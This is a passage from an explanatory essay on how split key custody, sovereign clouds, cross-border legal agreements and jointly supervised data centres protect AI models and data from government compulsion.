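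Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with different results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had acted illegally and had wanted to make "a public example" of a critic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges split two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to block military uses. The dissenting judge, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, said that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

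The majority's fear resembles the one that leads customers to ask for attestation and public logs. Those tools could show that nobody had changed the model since the Pentagon tested it, but they could not settle whether Anthropic may set limits at all.

The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. But other companies can see what may happen if they refuse, and most large cloud providers also have government contracts. A custodian that earns billions from a state might agree to an informal request instead of requiring an order. No court would then examine the request, and the custodian might also lose the legal immunity that comes with a proper order.

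States can also use licences to compel providers. In 2003, American agencies made a Singaporean company sign a security agreement before it could buy a stake in Global Crossing, an American operator of undersea cables. The agreement required the company to run a network centre on American soil that officials could visit at 30 minutes' notice, and to have screened American citizens handle surveillance requests.

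### A state can put the pieces together itself

Companies that collude have to find each other, agree on terms and trust each other to keep quiet. A state can avoid these steps by ordering each custodian separately to hand over only its own share. None of the custodians needs to know that the others have received orders, and the state combines the shares on its own computers.

Fear of exposure then has much less effect. A company under orders compares the expected loss from exposure with the cost of refusing. With the $3 billion loss assumed earlier and a 1% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $30 million, or 120 days of fines at $250,000 a day. If the company expects to lose in court anyway, obeying is cheaper. The gag lowers the chance of exposure, immunity from lawsuits lowers the loss, and customers may forgive a company that had no choice.

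The cryptographic deterrents fail for related reasons:

- Traceable shares don't help an owner if the state keeps the leaked material to itself. Even with that evidence, a court would have to punish the custodian for obeying the law.
- Under a snitching scheme, the state would hold the proof of a leak, and it has no wish to send it to a smart contract.
- A race to report never starts, because only the state learns the secret, and a gag may forbid custodians to report anything.

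Splitting custody and auditing makes a state's work harder in some ways. The state has to identify enough custodians and have legal grounds for an order to each. More companies, lawyers and engineers learn of the demand, and any of them might leak it. If each of three custodians has an independent 10% chance of going to court, there is a 27% chance that at least one will. However, their decisions are unlikely to be independent, and one ruling for the government would discourage the others from going to court.

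In the adversary structure described earlier, a state that can compel several custodians counts as a single attacker that controls all of them. If all three custodians are in one country, a 3-of-3 rule offers no more technical protection from that country's government than a single custodian would.

### The case for lawful access

Unlike a thief, a state can have legitimate reasons to demand data. Judges issue warrants because some evidence exists only on a company's servers, and the victims of fraud, child abuse or a cyberattack have a strong claim to it. AI adds new reasons. If somebody uses a model to break into a hospital's network, investigators will need the prompts to find out who did it and what else they attacked. A system that no court could reach would protect the attacker's prompts as well as those of the hospital's doctors.

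Supporters of section 702 say it has stopped terrorist attacks and drug shipments. According to KIOS, the government told reporters that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Outsiders can't check that figure, and even if it is right, other sources might be able to replace some of that intelligence. Many critics in Congress accept the collection of foreigners' messages and object mainly to warrantless searches for Americans' messages.

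The power to stop a service can also prevent harm. If a model turned out to help people make weapons, waiting for the developer to agree to withdraw it could be disastrous. Even while Fable was suspended, Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected that the process used in this case was not transparent, fair or based on technical facts.

History gives some reason to insist on such a process. In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step cites an opinion in which a surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches on protesters and on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The court could count them because the FBI had logged them.

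Split custody is compatible with lawful access if the custodians can answer narrow requests. Each custodian could check that a judge had signed the order, decrypt only the files named in it, and log what was done. Anyone using a forged warrant would have to fool several legal departments, and a corrupt official could not use a stolen master key to browse everyone's files. Investigators would have to wait for several companies to respond, which could be dangerous in an emergency such as a kidnapping. The custodians would therefore need staff on duty at night and a fast procedure agreed in advance.

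## Placing providers in different countries

A government that can order all three custodians of a key to hand over their shares can get the key without anyone else's help. If the custodians are in France, Brazil and Japan, each government can directly order only one of them, and one share is useless by itself. But a company can operate in one country, have owners in another and run software written in a third, and each of those countries has some power over it.

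### Where a state can apply pressure

The table compares three systems. SVR3 is Signal's key recovery system. Microsoft Cloud Germany opened in 2016 with a German company, T-Systems, controlling access to customers' data. S3NS is a French cloud that runs Google's software.

| Place | What a state there can do | SVR3 | Microsoft Cloud Germany | S3NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Fine the company or prosecute its directors | United States | Germany (T-Systems), United States (Microsoft) | France |
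| Parent company | Order it to instruct its subsidiary | United States | Germany (Deutsche Telekom), United States (Microsoft) | France (Thales) |
| Data centre | Seize the machines or cut the power | Several locations | Germany | France |
| Staff | Question or arrest people who have access | Signal's and the three clouds' | T-Systems', with Microsoft engineers under escort | S3NS's |
| Chip supplier | Block sales, or make it vouch for a fake chip | United States | United States | United States |
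| Source of updates | Order a leaky version or hold back repairs | United States (Signal) | United States (Microsoft) | United States (Google) |

American courts have jurisdiction over all three of SVR3's cloud companies and over Signal itself. Moving the servers to Germany, India and Brazil would have changed only the data centre row, because the CLOUD Act also covers data that American companies store abroad.

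### The German data trustee

Microsoft planned its German cloud when Europeans had become suspicious of American technology companies. In 2013 Edward Snowden had revealed how the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected data from these companies. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbour, an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. A month later, Microsoft (2015) announced two data centres, in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, where T-Systems would act as data trustee. A data trustee is a custodian that controls access to data on machines that run another company's service. The cloud opened in September 2016, according to Microsoft (2016).

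An article published by Microsoft explains how its engineers got access:

1. The engineer gave a reason, such as a customer's request for support, and named the systems and the period involved.
2. T-Systems decided whether to allow it. Microsoft could not grant itself access.
3. T-Systems watched the engineer at work, and the system kept a log that Microsoft could not reach.
4. Access ended automatically when the period was over.

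Visitors to the buildings also needed T-Systems' approval and an escort. An outside authority had to approve every new certificate, so that Microsoft could not create one itself and use it to access the data. Customers signed an additional contract with T-Systems (Deutsche Telekom, 2015).

The arrangement was meant to leave Microsoft with neither the right nor the means to fetch the data, even if an American court ordered the company to hand it over. T-Systems would handle governments' requests. Directions on Microsoft (2015), an analyst firm, warned that no American or European court had tested this model.

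The trustee's escorts could watch an engineer's session, but Microsoft still wrote the software, so an escort might have missed a leak hidden in an update. Customers also depended on T-Systems, and therefore on the German state. AFP's *Microsoft agrees to store customer data in privacy-minded Germany* (2015) noted recent German press reports that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly cooperated with the NSA on a large scale.

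The service closed for commercial reasons. In August 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers, explaining that customers' needs had shifted and that the cloud's isolation limited its flexibility. Petri's *Changes to Azure Germany Operations* reports that customers needed a separate account from the one they used for Microsoft's other clouds, which doubled their administrative work, and that they paid more and got new features later. It seems that too few customers wanted protection from American orders enough to accept these drawbacks. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* gives the closing date as 29 October 2021 and recommends newer German data centres that connect to Microsoft's global network and have no trustee.

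T-Systems later took on a narrower role, managing encryption for customers of Amazon's cloud, according to Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems data protection for the AWS cloud*.

### What American companies told the French parliament

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without explicit authorisation. "No, I cannot guarantee that," he replied, as quoted in it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* adds that Microsoft's representatives said the company would provide data if compelled. A truthful lawyer at any American cloud company would have had to say much the same. Carniaux was describing Microsoft's legal duty, and his answer did not address whether Microsoft could read a particular customer's files.

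A committee of the lower house pressed Microsoft, Google and Amazon's AWS further in May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records their answers under oath. Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the inquiry, asked what they would do if an American judge upheld a demand and no appeals were left. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said the company challenged every demand in court and had never disclosed data from a European public administration, but she mentioned one case in three years involving a private company. AWS said it had never given the American government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Only Google's representative said plainly that his company cooperates when a judge orders it to.

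Philippe Latombe, the committee's chairman, doubted that companies could give exact totals when some demands are secret. AWS insisted that its total included them. Google said that American law stopped it from discussing the foreign intelligence demands it receives, and that it published only a range for their number, such as 0 to 500. Outsiders therefore can't check the companies' claims that they have disclosed nothing.

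### S3NS, Bleu and Amazon's European cloud

France's cybersecurity agency certifies clouds for sensitive data under a standard called SecNumCloud, which is meant to protect the data from foreign laws as well as hackers. Google told the committee that the standard excludes it because it is an American company with American shareholders. Google therefore supplies its technology to S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls. Google has an observer's seat, without a vote or veto. Getting S3NS ready took five years, and the agency certified it in December 2025.

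Bleu is a similar arrangement between Microsoft and two French companies, Orange and Capgemini. Microsoft says that it owns no part of Bleu and does not control its operations, and that Bleu's machines are not physically connected to Microsoft's public cloud. Both ventures go further than the German trustee did, because a French company runs the whole service instead of supervising an American one.

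Amazon kept ownership of its European Sovereign Cloud, which launched in January 2026 with its machines, staff and management in the EU. Amazon says the cloud could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. That would help if a cable broke or an American order ended outside support. It gives less protection against an order to Amazon itself, which owns the subsidiary and writes its software. Amazon also told the committee that it designs parts of Nitro, its protected hardware, in Germany. This gives the German state some influence, but the American government can still give Amazon orders.

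S3NS and Bleu therefore separate legal control better than Amazon does, but still depend on American software. If the US government banned Google from sending updates, S3NS could continue to run the version it had, but nobody would repair its security flaws. A hidden leak in an update would have to get past S3NS's own engineers. Google's representative also told the committee that the French agency had said no cloud was entirely French.

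S3NS does not protect customers from the French government, which is the largest shareholder in Thales. French authorities also often demand data. Google said it receives almost 15,000 requests a year in France and answers 80% of them.

European governments are writing such distinctions into their purchasing rules. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, scores bidders separately on matters such as legal exposure, operations and supply chain. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict suppliers from countries it considers a security risk. That would help with the chip and update rows, but only if Europe had other suppliers.

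France has been debating a bill on the hosting of public data. According to a Sénat report, a committee narrowed the bill's scope, partly because some local authorities would have struggled with the cost and technical work. The version the senators passed relies on an existing French law about sensitive data, according to a later Assemblée nationale report.

### Agreements that bring jurisdictions back together

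Police have long asked other countries for evidence through mutual legal assistance. One government sends a request to another, whose courts then order the local company to hand over the evidence. The European Commission has estimated that the process takes about ten months.

Suppose three custodians are in three different countries, and one of the governments wants the key. It can order its own custodian to cooperate, and each of the other two governments has an independent 50% chance of agreeing to help. The government then has a 25% chance of getting the key under a 3-of-3 rule, where it needs help from both, and a 75% chance under a 2-of-3 rule, where it needs help from only one. If all three custodians were in its own country, it could get the key without another government's help.

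When governments are slow to cooperate, refreshing shares gives custodians one technical advantage, because a share that arrives from abroad months later won't combine with an older one. But governments can ask for the data to be frozen while they wait, and refreshing no longer helps if all the custodians have to keep their shares from the same day.

Newer agreements avoid most of the delay. Under the CLOUD Act, the United States can sign agreements with other countries that let each side's police send orders directly to the other's companies. One with Britain took effect in 2022 and one with Australia in 2024. The foreign government may not target Americans, and the agreements can't require companies to be able to decrypt data.

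The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, goes further by letting an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce or preserve evidence wherever the data is, as Microsoft told the French committee. The provider normally has ten days to produce the evidence, or eight hours in an emergency. For messages and other content, a judge must approve the order, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In many cases the authority must also notify the provider's host country, which can object on limited grounds.

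If a key share counts as content, custodians in France, Germany and Ireland offer little more protection from a French criminal investigation than three custodians in France. The regulation doesn't require anyone to decrypt data, but a state that obtains enough shares can decrypt the data itself. The regulation doesn't cover intelligence agencies, so using three countries offers more protection against them than against criminal investigators.

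Intelligence agencies have their own arrangements for sharing information, which courts and companies rarely see. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s. An agency that gets a share at home can pass it to an ally. However, allies don't always cooperate. AFP cited a German radio report that Germany's BND had spied on the FBI and the French foreign minister.

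A developer should therefore count blocs of cooperating states instead of countries, and may need one list of blocs for police and another for intelligence agencies. The clearest separation is between rivals such as the United States and China, which have no CLOUD Act agreement. But few American developers would want a Chinese custodian, and the US government might not allow them to use one.

### States that can block

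A foreign government can also withhold a share. Suppose three governments each have an independent 2% chance per year of ordering their custodian to stop cooperating. With a 3-of-3 rule, the chance that the developer loses access is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. With a 2-of-3 rule it is only 0.12%, but then a government needs only one foreign ally to read everything.

A 3-of-5 rule avoids both problems if no bloc contains more than two custodians, for example with two in one bloc, two in another and one in a third. No single bloc can then gather the three shares needed to read the key or withhold the three needed to block recovery.

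The same arithmetic suits transparency logs even better. In the earlier example of ten witnesses and seven required signatures, it takes four witnesses to support a false history or to stop the log from growing. If no bloc has more than three witnesses, no bloc can use them to do either. Witnesses hold no secrets and do very little work, so finding ten of them around the world is far easier than finding ten custodians for a model's key. The log's operator still has to be in some country, and the government there can shut it down.

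Fear that a government will cut off access to a provider is now a reason to use providers in different countries. Chatelain told American companies that their government had used legal tools meant for fighting terrorism to impose sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. A court in that position would want a provider whose service the American government could not cut off.

Spreading hosts across countries has the opposite effect from spreading custodians, because a host needs the whole model. Each additional country where the model runs gives another government the chance to order a copy or open the server.

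Export controls also limit the choice of country. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 it also issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, but withdrew it that May. American rules generally don't treat moving a properly encrypted file abroad as an export, with exceptions for some countries, but giving a foreigner the key can count as an export. The rules contain no provision on a single share of a key, which can't decrypt anything by itself, so a developer would need legal advice before sending one abroad. The American order on Fable 5, which covered foreign nationals everywhere, would also have prevented a foreign auditor from testing the model.

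### Near enough to be fast

Distance matters little for a key, but it matters a great deal when providers run a model in shares. Take the earlier example of a model that needs 4,000 round trips for each token. The speed of light in fibre sets a minimum for the waiting:

| Location of the two providers | One round trip | Waiting per token |
|---|---|---|
| Two buildings 200 metres apart | 2 microseconds | 8 milliseconds |
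| Frankfurt and Zurich, about 300 km apart | 3 milliseconds | 12 seconds |
| Frankfurt and northern Virginia, about 6,500 km apart | 65 milliseconds | 4 minutes 20 seconds |

Real cables take longer routes, and the computing time comes on top.

Liu and colleagues, who want providers to build on the same city block, acknowledge that neighbouring data centres "may share the same political authority". They call this a minor difference, because many uses involve organisations in one country anyway. That is fair for two German hospitals that want to pool their records, but if a developer fears the government, putting all the providers under that government removes most of the benefit of splitting the workload.

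The proposed solution for parties in different countries is to use two buildings, one on each side of a shared border. This would work technically in a city such as Basel, where Switzerland meets France and Germany. But neighbouring countries friendly enough to allow it usually also help each other's police, and the United States and China could not use this arrangement because they share no border.

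### Data centres that rivals watch together

Researchers have considered shared facilities for a different purpose, checking whether rival states are keeping an agreement to limit AI. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed verifying training runs with a cluster of chips that both sides trust. The cluster would repeat selected parts of a run without revealing the model to the inspectors. No rival states are known to operate such a cluster.

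Gloria Z examines what such states would need from protected hardware. She thinks relying only on chip makers from one country is probably unacceptable, since a government could press them to add a back door or certify false attestations. Inspectors would also need hardware designs they can examine and a way to account for every chip on the site. Attestation alone can't account for every chip, because it describes one protected virtual machine and the operator could start a second one on the same hardware for secret work.

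Her example is a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hides 1% of that capacity, it has 10¹⁷ operations a second. In about 116 days, it could do 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Inspectors would therefore have to find even small amounts of missing computation. They could compare the declared work with the site's power use and network traffic. They could also send surprise questions that a GPU can answer in time only if it has the declared weights in its memory.

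Joint supervision would help most against physical attacks. If guards from both states had to be present whenever anybody opened a server, neither side could secretly install an interposer, provided the guards could recognise one. Each side would also worry that the other's technicians were spies.

The country hosting a data centre could still seize it. Estonia has legal protection against this for the copies of important state records it keeps in a data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's authorities can't enter Estonia's part of the centre without permission, as with an embassy. Rival countries would want more than a legal promise. The self-wiping cages that Liu and colleagues proposed would let both sides withdraw without leaving the model behind, but either side could also end the project by disturbing a cage and triggering the wipe.

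Even a well-guarded site covers only what is inside it, so states would still need to know where the other chips were. Gloria Z thinks AI is significantly harder to control than nuclear material because anyone with a model's weights can copy them and carry them across a border.

### Measures that work in any country

A customer that keeps its own encryption key doesn't depend on its cloud provider's nationality. De Bilbao told the French committee that Microsoft can't provide readable data when the key is in the customer's vault. A government then has to demand the data from the customer, who learns of the demand and can challenge it. For stored files, keeping the key is simpler and cheaper than using a sovereign cloud. It doesn't protect data while an ordinary server is processing it, though releasing the key only to attested confidential hardware can reduce this exposure.

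Public notice and a waiting period protect against changed software. Suppose the machines refuse to run any new version until its fingerprint has been in a public log for two weeks. A government can forbid the developer to talk about an order to change the software, but reviewers in other countries can still examine the new code and warn people. Connell and colleagues explain that SVR3 also gave users a choice, because each user's app could decide whether to store its secret on a new version.

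The two-week delay is a problem for urgent repairs because it leaves a known vulnerability open for a long time. One compromise is to let the developer switch a service off at once but still make it wait two weeks to replace the software. Users would lose the service for a while. Many would prefer that to an unexamined update, but a hospital that relied on the service might not.

Destroying shares is the most drastic measure. Custodians could delete a share on a set date unless the owner renewed it, just as SVR3's enclaves deleted keys after a fixed number of guesses. Under a 3-of-3 rule, one deletion makes the key unrecoverable even if a state already has the other two shares, while a 2-of-3 rule requires two custodians to delete theirs.

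A custodian that destroys its share after an order arrives may be committing a crime, so deletion has to be routine and set up in advance. A court can also suspend the routine, as one did when it ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that the company would normally have deleted. Hardware built so that nobody can stop the deletion would keep deleting despite such an order, but a judge might question the custodian's reasons for installing it.

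Destruction also can't recall a copy that has already left, or clear the memory of a machine that is still running the model. And the owner loses the data after any mistake, such as a missed renewal or a false alarm. Destruction suits old conversations and checkpoints that nobody expects to need again, but a developer is unlikely to risk the only copy of its best model on a timer.
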